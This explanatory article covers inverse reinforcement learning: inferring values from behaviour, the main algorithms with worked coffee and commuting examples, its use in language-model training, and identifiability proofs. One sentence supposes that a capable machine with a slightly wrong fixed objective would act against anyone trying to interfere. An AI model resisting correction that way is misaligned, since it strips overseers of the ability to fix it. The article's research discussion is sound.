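# Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption that human behaviour shows human values

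## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what it assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, including a person. Engineers use IRL to teach robots skills that are hard to write down as rules, and biologists use it to study animals. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, have proposed using it to help machines learn what people value. This last use works only if people's behaviour is a reliable guide to what they think they should do.

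### From reward to behaviour, and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward. Take a person making coffee in the morning. The kitchen is always in some state (beans unground, kettle cold, cup empty), and the person can grind the beans, boil the kettle for a cup of instant, or go back to bed. Each action leads, with some probability, to a new state. A reward function assigns each of these transitions a number for how good it is for the person. Suppose the numbers are −1 for each chore, +10 for drinking fresh coffee and +6 for drinking instant. A policy specifies what the person does in every state, or how likely they are to take each action.

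Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the person has to wait for it, so a course of action that brings rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on is worth

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total. With γ = 0.9, grinding, brewing and then drinking fresh coffee comes to −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Boiling the kettle and drinking instant comes to −1 + 5.4 = 4.4, so fresh coffee is the better choice. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 1.0 for fresh and 2.0 for instant, so instant is better for a person this impatient.

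IRL runs this calculation backwards, so the observer has to find the numbers from what happens in the kitchen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same example in a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. A domestic robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. From this it should work out that people value coffee in the morning.

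Suppose the owner takes the instant coffee. They may like it nearly as much as fresh coffee, they may like fresh coffee far better but be impatient, or they may be patient and love fresh coffee but have forgotten that there are beans in the cupboard. The robot can't tell which from one morning. More mornings would help, since the forgetful owner will go back to grinding once the beans are in plain view, but to draw any conclusion the robot's designer still has to assume something about how a reward turns into action. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. It links a person's reward function to what the person does, including their errors, and every IRL algorithm needs one. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that the person always follows the best policy. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality,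 allows mistakes but assumes that worse ones are rarer.

### Where the idea came from

Russell set out the problem in a 1998 conference paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. A learner receives a record of an agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, a record of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the agent's surroundings and body. It must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for this task, which they intended for acquiring a skill from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of such systems. Ng and Russell also assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is a modest assumption about an expert demonstrating a skill but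 a very large one about everything people do.

The usual reason for learning a reward function instead of copying actions, given in the McGill slides, is that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. For example, a robot that had learned that its owner values coffee could plan new movements for a kitchen with the coffee machine on the other side, where memorised arm movements would be useless.

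Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate a demonstrator and using it to learn what people want. The inferred reward must match the demonstrator's real aims for the second purpose, but the match hardly matters for imitation, provided that the machine performs well. This difference affects what counts as evidence that IRL works. For example, researchers have used IRL to teach a model helicopter aerobatics, which is good evidence that the method can teach skills but almost no evidence that it can infer a pilot's values.

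Economists had a related idea much earlier. Revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, is the idea that choices show what a person prefers. A shopper who takes apples when pears are available at the same price shows that they like apples at least as much. Critics have long objected to inferring preferences from choices. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a plain-language account of their work, Skalse and Abate explain that work on eliciting preferences mostly deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them, in which an action such as grinding coffee beans may be worth taking only for what it leads to.

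### Why alignment researchers took it up

Russell turned to IRL to address a different problem, the difficulty of stating objectives by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that, outside laboratories and board games, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed and slightly wrong objective would pursue it anyway, and would take steps against anyone who tried to interfere. If people cannot write their values down, perhaps a machine can learn them by watching. In the 2015 interview, Russell offered IRL as one way for a machine to get an approximation of human values. He hoped this would work "to the extent that our values are revealed in our behavior".

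In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell made this one of three principles for designing AI. The first two are that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those are. The third reads: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell's team at Berkeley and like-minded groups at Stanford, the University of Texas and elsewhere had spent several years developing methods along these lines. Russell's own framework is the assistance game, in which a machine starts by assigning probabilities to the rewards a person might have and updates them as the two interact. Unlike in plain IRL, the person's actions depend on the machine's presence, so the person may try to teach it.

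How much the third principle claims depends on what counts as behaviour, and Russell defines it broadly. In another interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he includes novels, because readers learn about people from the choices characters make. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he treats a hand on the off switch as evidence that the machine was doing something its owner did not want. Behaviour in this broad sense also includes survey answers, which makes the principle hard to deny, since a machine has hardly any other way to learn what people think. The disputed assumption is narrower. It is that the record of what people do as they drive, shop, click, help a stranger or walk past is a dependable guide to what they think they should do.

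### Two inferences, either of which can fail

Inferring a person's values from a record of their behaviour takes two steps. The first is to infer the reward that drove the behaviour. The second is to infer from that reward the person's considered judgement, which is what they think they should do when they have time and information to think.

An example from the TED talk shows how a robot could correctly infer a person's reward but not their judgement of it. Russell imagines a listener who sneaks down at night to take things from the fridge and does not want a robot that does the same. He replies that the robot would understand the motive rather than copy the behaviour, and might help the person resist. He is right about copying, but suppose the robot has correctly inferred that at midnight the person wants cheesecake more than sleep. To help them resist, it must also know that they would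 rather not give in. It cannot learn this from the trip to the fridge alone and would need other evidence, such as a diet book on the shelf or a remark at breakfast.

By values, Russell clearly means a person's considered judgements. In the talk he defines values as whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. In the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he adds that he means which possible future people would like to see unfold, not just which kinds of pizza they like. The motive a person acts on at midnight is not yet a preference in that sense.

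### The strong form and the weak form

Some philosophers hold a strong form of the assumption, which is that people do what they value. They deny that a person's free choices can conflict with their real judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* attributes to Socrates and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare the view that nobody can fully and genuinely believe they ought to do one thing while doing another. The contemporary philosopher Rebecca Roache takes a similar view in *There is no such thing as weak will*, arguing that when someone hits the snooze button while feeling that they ought to get up, the choice shows what they truly value.

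The strong form is a poor foundation for IRL, even though, if it were true, it would make the inference from reward to judgement safe, at least for deliberate choices. Its certainty comes from how it defines a judgement. However sincerely the person says that they should get up, pressing snooze is taken to show that they did not fully mean it. No experiment could refute this definition, and it is of little use to a designer, because people who regret the lie-in at noon would still object to a machine that arranged one for them every day. The strong form also does not cover mistakes, since someone who accidentally puts salt in their coffee has not revealed a taste for salt.

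The weak form of the assumption is that behaviour contains evidence of people's values, which can be inferred using a correct model of how people behave. People may err often, as long as the model describes how they err. Russell holds this position and defends it with the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee made a move that lost the game, but as Russell told the TED audience, "That doesn't mean he wanted to lose." Similarly, Russell argues that a machine that took a blundering chess player to be perfectly rational would conclude that the player preferred to lose. To infer the player's preferences from the move, the machine needs a model of human thinking that includes its limits.

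People infer one another's goals from behaviour all the time, which is a good argument for Russell's view. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell describes watching someone press buttons at a cash machine and take the money. The observer sees a person getting cash. If the person steps back and does it all again, the observer starts to wonder about theft, then spots a camera and realises that this is a film set. Context helps the observer work out the person's immediate purpose. But strangers are not obviously good at seeing whether the person thinks they should be taking out that much money.

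The chess reply works against the claim that a single human error ruins the inference. But games are an easier case because everybody knows beforehand that the players are trying to win, so an observer can hold the goal fixed and treat the losing move as evidence of the player's limits. With values, the goal is unknown. Someone who passes a beggar without giving may be mean, or late, or may not have seen him, and the observer has to infer both the goal and the error from the same act. Several proofs show that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

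The model would also have to be very complex. In the 2015 interview, Russell estimated that a person performs about 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and that travelling to a conference to give a talk takes about 1.3 billion. People don't plan each of these actions. They commit to large steps, such as booking a flight, and sort out the taxi when they land. An observer who treated every footstep as a choice among all possible futures would misread nearly all of their behaviour.

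Russell does not claim to have such a model. In conference slides, Russell (2017) says people make the work hard because they are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and computationally limited, as well as nasty and all different. In the podcast interview, he says the gap between actual humans and an idealised human with stable, consistent preferences is probably the most difficult part of his programme conceptually. If someone's preferences are circular, so that whichever pizza they get, they would prefer a different one, no machine can satisfy them. If what they want for tomorrow changes overnight, the machine has to follow either the earlier preference or the later one. A better behavioural model would not remove these difficulties, because the person may have no settled judgement for their behaviour to reflect.

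### How behaviour and judgement come apart

Where a person does have a considered judgement, their behaviour can depart from it in at least five ways:

- Slips: a person reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt.
- Ignorance: a sixteen-year-old chooses the coal mine over the library with no idea how either job would feel.
- Bias: a person remembers a holiday by its high point and its last day, and books the next one accordingly.
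- Weak will: a person thinks they should get up, and presses snooze.
- Haste: a driver swerves in under a second, before weighing who is standing where.

Slips do the least harm because they are random, so an occasional mistake with the salt barely affects the average over a hundred mornings. Ignorance is manageable if the observer knows what the person believed. Bias and weak will push behaviour in the same direction every time, so watching a hundred mornings of snoozing only makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion, unless the behavioural model allows for them. Haste could be worse, because if the driver had no time to weigh anything, the swerve may contain no evidence of their values for any model to recover.

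### What each kind of evidence can test

Proofs can test the weak form at its limit by showing whether unlimited data on behaviour would be enough to determine the reward, or how inaccurate the inferred reward can be when the behavioural model is wrong. They can't show which mistakes people really make, which is an empirical question. Simulations can measure the error in the inferred reward because the programmer chose the true reward, but the simulated person makes only the kinds of mistakes the programmer thought of.

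Laboratory experiments are the most direct test of the inference from reward to considered judgement. Researchers can record what people do in a hurry and compare it with what people think is right when they have time, though usually with small stakes or in a virtual scene. Systems in use, such as recommenders that learn from clicks, have real stakes and enormous numbers of users, but they mostly lack any record of what those users think they should have clicked on.

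Surveys and ratings collect people's judgements directly. But giving an answer is also behaviour, and haste and bias can affect it like any other. Philosophers who look for reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and their verdicts on cases until the two are consistent, would not take a first answer as final.

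## How an algorithm computes a reward from demonstrations

An IRL algorithm takes demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, and searches for a reward function that would explain them. The behavioural model determines what counts as an explanation, and the main methods differ mostly in which model they use.

For example, a walker has two routes to work. Route A takes 15 minutes and passes a bakery, where the walker buys a pastry. Route B takes 10 minutes and has no bakery. Over ten days, the walker takes route A eight times and route B twice. Most people would guess that the walker likes pastries and puts up with the detour.

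Many IRL methods describe each option by a few features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Here the features are minutes and pastries, so the reward for a trip is

w₁ × minutes + w₂ × pastries

and the algorithm has to find the two weights. The designer chooses the features. If the walker really takes route A to avoid a barking dog, an algorithm that knows only about minutes and pastries will credit the dog's effect to one of those.

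### If the person always chooses best

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observed policy is optimal, so each observed choice gives an inequality. Suppose the coffee drinker with γ = 0.9 grinds beans and brews fresh coffee instead of making instant. Each chore costs c, drinking fresh coffee is worth f, and drinking instant is worth i. If the choice was optimal, then −c − 0.9c + 0.81f is at least −c + 0.9i. With c = 1 and i = 6, fresh coffee must be worth at least about 7.8, but the inequality sets no upper limit, so values of 8 and 800 both fit the choice.

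For a world with a finite number of states, Ng and Russell wrote all these inequalities as one condition, which must hold for every alternative action a:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is a list of rewards, one for each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person takes the observed action, Pₐ is the same table for the alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps behaving as observed. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one the alternative would lead to. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels out of the condition, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

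A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to pick one reward from the many that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the two rules they used. The first favours rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best one by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the algorithm can't widen the margin just by scaling them all up. The second favours small rewards, using a penalty that pushes the reward in most states to exactly zero. With these rules the search becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The rules only make the answer simpler, and neither is based on evidence about what people want.

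An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour cannot recover the walker's clear preference for route A. Someone who always chooses the best route would take both only if they were equal in value, so 5w₁ + w₂ = 0. The assumption rules out a person who prefers one route but sometimes takes the other.

### Matching the person's averages

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a method for tasks such as highway driving. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down how much weight to give a safe following distance relative to speed or a slight preference for the middle lane. They assumed that the driver is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, but may not succeed.

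When the reward is a weighted sum, the total reward a policy earns depends only on its average feature totals. The walker averages 14 minutes and 0.8 pastries a day. A robot that takes route A on a random 80% of days has the same averages, so it earns exactly as much reward as the walker, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its average features.
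2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If even that margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, some random mixture of the collected policies comes close to the demonstrator's averages. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of possible situations. This makes the method practical for driving, where no two stretches of traffic are the same.

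The proof covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". It doesn't need to, because a policy that matches the walker's averages does as well as the walker under all the candidate weights. This is a problem for learning values, because the robot also matches behaviour that the walker considers a mistake. Suppose the walker, on reflection, thinks eight pastries in ten days is too many. By that judgement, the robot's trips are exactly as good as the walker's, because they include just as many pastries.

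### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality turns the idea that worse mistakes are rarer into a formula. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and then acting optimally ever after. The probability that the person takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b that is available. The noise parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person ignores value and chooses at random. As β grows, the person gets closer and closer to choosing optimally.

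For the patient coffee drinker, fresh coffee was worth 6.2 and instant 4.4, a difference of 1.8. Leaving aside the option of going back to bed, the formula gives these chances of choosing fresh coffee:

| β | Chance of fresh coffee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 99.6% |

A larger difference in value makes choices more reliable, just as a larger β does. With β = 1, a person choosing between two drinks that differ in value by 0.1 picks the better one 52% of the time, while a person facing a difference of 10 almost always does. Because β multiplies every value, behaviour alone can't separate it from the scale of the rewards. Someone with β = 1 and a difference of 1.8 behaves exactly like someone with β = 0.1 and a difference of 18, although the second person cares more about the choice and chooses less carefully. A designer who wants to know how much something matters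 to a person therefore has to get β from a source other than behaviour, or assume it.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of training methods, gives a second derivation of the same formula, taken from the economics of choice. Suppose a person adds a random amount to the value of each option and then picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the person picks each option with exactly the probability the formula gives. Economists call this the logit model.

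The random amounts in this derivation favour no particular option, so the formula allows for slips but not for bias or weak will. For this reason, some researchers have built behavioural models that include specific human biases.

### A probability for every reward

The methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng look for a single reward or policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every possible reward function a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which is how likely each reward seemed before any behaviour was recorded. It then uses Boltzmann rationality to work out how probable the demonstrations would be under each reward, and multiplies:

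P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The result, called the posterior, keeps all the rewards that fit the data, weighted by how plausible they were at the start and how well they predict what the person did.

The method also assumes that the person is already trying to earn reward and is not exploring, which rules out a newcomer who takes route A to see where it goes. It assumes too that the person's policy stays the same over time and does not depend on what they did before. A walker who is tired of pastries by Thursday breaks this second assumption, unless the designer includes how many pastries they have eaten that week in the description of the situation.

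The prior lets the designer include background knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one prior for worlds in which most states have negligible reward and another for planning problems, where a few goals have large rewards and everything else has a small or negative reward. They also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case, in which the rule about small rewards acts as a prior. The algorithm returns the single most probable reward when the demonstrator is optimal and the prior favours rewards near zero.

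Calculating the posterior exactly is too hard in all but tiny problems, so their program takes a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step it considers a slightly different reward and moves to it with a probability that depends on how well the new reward fits. The rewards it visits are a sample from the posterior. In simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, the average of these samples was much closer to the true reward than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated demonstrators were imperfect, since one kind had not finished learning and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The experiments are a fair test of robustness to those two faults, but neither kind of demonstrator had human habits.

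Few people use Bayesian IRL on large problems. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) reports that the method had worked only in relatively simple settings, and calls maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching averages. Many different patterns of behaviour can have the same averages, and Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The pattern with the highest entropy is the one that matches the averages and otherwise favours no path over any other. In a world without chance, the probability of a whole path is then

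P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z

where f is the list of feature totals along the path, w · f is their weighted sum and Z makes the probabilities of all the paths add up to one. This has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality, but it applies to whole paths instead of single actions.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths between two places. At the start, the traveller can take path 3 or a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. A model that applies the exponential formula to each action gives the two first steps equal chances, so path 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. For the return trip along the same roads, it gives different percentages. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third in both directions.

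To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares what the person did with what the current weights predict, and changes each weight in proportion to the gap:

change in weights ∝ observed average features − predicted average features

If the person passes more bakeries than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on bakeries. When the predictions match the person's behaviour on every feature, the weights make the demonstrations as probable as they can be. If each action has only one possible outcome, the algorithm can't get stuck on weights that are merely better than similar ones, although several sets of weights may tie for best.

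Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described roads by 22 features, such as speed, number of lanes and type of turn, and trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77% for the action-by-action model and 72% for predicting the fastest route. This is good evidence that the method can predict drivers' routes, but it doesn't establish that the weights are the drivers' values. The researchers had no other record of what the drivers cared about, and a model based only on speed did nearly as well.

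The 2008 method handles chance only approximately. If an action can turn out in several ways, maximising the entropy of the whole path favours actions with uncertain results, which are sometimes risky. Gleave and Toyer explain how causal entropy avoids this by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. In Skalse and Abate's version of the model, the person maximises the discounted total of reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step. This person allows for future slips, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person judges each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on, but slips again at the next step.

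The bonus gives every possible action some probability, so no demonstration is impossible under the model. Gleave and Toyer call this important for modelling humans, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks. But the model still treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite work from 2021 that found observable differences between human data and data generated by the standard models.

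### A walker who seems to like long walks

With only two routes and one decision, the maximum-entropy model and Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 are the same. The odds of route A over route B are exp(5w₁ + w₂), because A takes five more minutes and includes one more pastry. The walker's odds were eight to two, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. A perfect fit therefore needs

5w₁ + w₂ = 1.39

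The algorithm starts with both weights at zero, so it predicts each route on half the days. That gives averages of 12.5 minutes and 0.5 pastries. The observed averages are 14 and 0.8, so the gaps are +1.5 minutes and +0.3 pastries. The algorithm raises both weights, the one on minutes five times as fast. As the model predicts route A more often, both gaps shrink, staying in a five-to-one ratio. They reach zero when the weights are about +0.27 per minute and +0.05 per pastry.

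The program's weights imply that the walker likes long walks and values a minute of walking as much as five pastries. The calculation is correct, and the model predicts route A on exactly 80% of days. But countless other pairs of weights give the same prediction. The last column below gives each pair's prediction if the bakery opened a second shop on route B, so that both routes included a pastry.

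| Per minute | Per pastry | Meaning | Route A after the second shop opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | −1.11 | Loves walking, dislikes pastries | 92% |
| +0.27 | +0.05 | Likes walking, barely notices pastries | 79% |
| 0 | +1.39 | Likes pastries, doesn't mind the time | 50% |
| −0.10 | +1.89 | Likes pastries, mildly dislikes walking | 38% |
| −1.00 | +6.39 | Loves pastries, hates walking | 1% |

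Every row fits the ten days of data equally well. The algorithm reaches the second row because it starts at zero and follows the gradient, and because the minutes are larger numbers than the pastry counts. The inferred values therefore depend on the unit of time. If the designer records hours instead of minutes, the program ends at +0.11 per hour and +1.38 per pastry on the same data, which would mean that the walker takes route A for the pastries.

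A Bayesian observer would at least report the uncertainty. The observed trips are equally probable under the first and fourth rows, so the data don't change the relative odds of those rows. If the observer initially thought a mild dislike of walking was twenty times more likely than the alternative, the odds are still twenty to one after ten days or ten thousand. Most people who guess that the walker likes pastries are similarly relying on what they already know about pastries and commuting.

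More varied behaviour would help distinguish the rows. A few days with the bakery shut would do so quickly, provided the walker's reasons for choosing stayed the same. But several proofs show that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

### Neural networks and adversarial training

Listing features by hand works for roads but hardly for camera images. From about 2015, researchers replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that computes a reward from raw data. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) learned such rewards from demonstrations to control robot motors. The designer no longer has to anticipate the barking dog, as long as the dog appears in the images. But a network can represent far more rewards than two weights can, so far more rewards fit the same demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer point out that these rewards may differ only in situations that the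 demonstrations never reached, and those are the situations where a machine most needs a reward.

Larger problems also make it expensive to compute what each new reward predicts. Adversarial methods avoid doing this from scratch by training the reward and the policy together. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard objective as

max over rewards, min over policies: (average reward of the person's behaviour − average reward of the policy's behaviour)

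The reward network learns to score the person's behaviour above the policy's, while the policy learns to raise its own score. As in the walker example, training raises the reward for observed behaviour and lowers it for predicted behaviour. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a second network called a discriminator estimates whether behaviour came from the person or the policy. The policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the person's.

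Once the policy behaves just like the person, a perfect discriminator can't tell the two apart and gives the same score to everything. This doesn't matter for imitation, because the policy is already trained, but a reward function that scores all behaviour equally can't be used to learn what the person values. Some variants, such as adversarial IRL, aim to recover a usable reward as well as a policy.

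Malomgré and Simoens also object to training the reward and the policy together, because the reward then depends on which situations the policy happened to explore, and engineers cannot easily inspect it, correct it or use it for another system. They propose learning a score directly from expert data, without a policy, and having people and automated testers search it for faults. They make this proposal in a position paper, illustrated with a toy world. The score measures how closely a situation resembles the expert data, so a good action that experts rarely take would start with a low score until somebody corrected it.

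### Training language models from demonstrations

Plain imitation does not infer a reward. In the bakery example, it would record only that the walker takes route A 80% of the time. An inferred reward would help if the bakery moved, but only if the reward was correct. A program with the weights +0.27 and +0.05 would still take the long way round.

Language models usually learn from demonstrations by plain imitation. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts paired with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* treats this as a form of behavioural cloning, which means learning by copying actions.

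The IRL version adds a reward r for each answer and assumes that answers follow a Boltzmann formula:

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(βr)

P₀ is the probability that the model would have given the answer before this training. Developers look for the reward that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. In practice, they have the model write its own answer, raise the reward for the human's answer and lower it for the model's, train the model on the new reward, and repeat. Learning from ratings applies much the same formula to pairs of answers that people have compared. According to the review, treating the human answer as the better one is reasonable if the demonstrators are experts. But the procedure lowers the reward for the model's answer even when that answer is better.

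The usual argument for the extra work of IRL is that an imitator's small errors accumulate. After one mistake, the imitator reaches a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where it is likely to make another. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the task's length. The review gives this as a reason to expect IRL to generalise better, but it also reports newer work in which imitation did not get worse on long tasks.

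Copying behaviour and inferring a reward from it are also not sharply distinct. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to a form of IRL, and recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. The logarithm of how often a writer uses each token is itself a reward that would reproduce their writing exactly. Being able to extract a reward from someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they were pursuing it.

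Interest in IRL for language models grew in 2025 because the standard methods don't suit every task. Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether a sum is correct, but most tasks have no checker. People can compare answers instead, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that collecting these comparisons is expensive and the results are noisy. Good examples are often easier to find, such as the highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, mentioned in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025).

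Cai and colleagues trained one language model to play two roles. As the policy, it generates reasoning and an answer to a question. As the critic, it compares its own answer with an expert's and must either identify the expert's or declare a tie. They included the tie because when a critic judges single answers, its judgments become random as the policy improves, and training becomes unstable. The model's accuracy was 13.7 points higher than that of the best other methods without a checker on an arithmetic puzzle, and 8.2 points higher on mathematics problems. In poetry, judged by another language model, its win rate against the expert poems was 19.1 points higher than theirs.

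Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward for the steps of an expert's reasoning, so the demonstrations must include that reasoning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps the automatic checker and adds a discriminator trained on human demonstrations, so the model receives reward for answers that are both correct and close to what people write.

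Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative comparison in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. They trained a model with a judge, a second language model that learns to estimate whether an answer came from the reference set. The judge is not shown the reasoning, and its estimate is the only reward. They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning and with an automatic checker on three tasks with known right answers. The figures are the best scores on held-out problems.

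| Task | Copying the reference answers | Learned judge | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Arithmetic puzzle in computer code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Working out a chemical formula from a molecule's text code | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

Copying fails at multiplication because the references contain only the products, so the model learns to write down a number without calculating it. A model rewarded for plausible answers can learn to work them out because doing so earns more reward. Copying did best in the chemistry task, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may matter less. They also trained the judge-based models for longer than the ones with a checker, so the small leads in the first two rows don't mean much.

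These results are impressive, but every reference answer was correct, so resembling the references was almost the same as being right. That isn't true of people's everyday behaviour, which includes mistakes. If the references had included a common mistake, the judge would have learned to reward it as often as it appeared.

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw each abstract beside a real one and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the same model before training and 21–37% for leading commercial models. Bou and colleagues note that the later abstracts argued more coherently and built their hypotheses on preliminary findings, which the model must have invented, since it had only a title. The scientists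 who wrote the real abstracts presumably cared whether their results had happened, but a judge that sees only a title and an abstract can't learn that from them.

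## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

A reward function is identifiable if enough data could single it out. The walker's reward function was not identifiable, however many mornings of the same kind the observer watched. Theorists study this problem by assuming that the observer knows the person's complete policy, which is the most that watching could reveal. If the observer still can't work something out from that, more data won't help.

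### A person who never makes mistakes

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two sources of uncertainty about a perfectly rational person's reward function. Some uncertainty comes from observing the person in too few environments, and experiments can remove it. The rest remains after any experiment because different reward functions can represent the same preferences.

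A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell found. Amin and Singh point out that no algorithm could reliably recognise a person who is indifferent, since that person might behave exactly like someone who loves coffee. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only with people who want something.

Behaviour also can't show what units rewards are measured in. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the best policy. Four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same choices as four states worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh compare this ambiguity to counting in dollars or cents and regard it as superficial. That is fair for one person considered alone, but if two housemates want different drinks and there is only one pot, their choices don't show which of them minds more. *Learning Sequential Mobility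 Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, points out that adding a constant can, however, change behaviour when the person controls how long an episode lasts. An extra point for every minute would add 15 to the walker's route A and only 10 to route B.

In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a less obvious change that leaves behaviour alone, reward shaping. It gives each state a number Φ, which can be anything, and changes the reward for every move:

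new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the example of the patient coffee drinker, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 when the beans are ground and 0 in every other state.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grind the beans | −1 | +3.5 |
| Brew | −1 | −6 |
| Drink fresh coffee | +10 | +10 |
| Discounted total | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Giving up after grinding now has a reward of −5 instead of 0. The shaped column therefore describes someone who enjoys grinding, can't stand brewing and hates to waste ground coffee. Shaping subtracts on leaving a state whatever it added on entering, so both columns lead to the same plans and a robot could safely maximise either. But the columns differ as descriptions of what the person likes, and a friend who relied on the shaped one to choose a gift might buy them a hand grinder.

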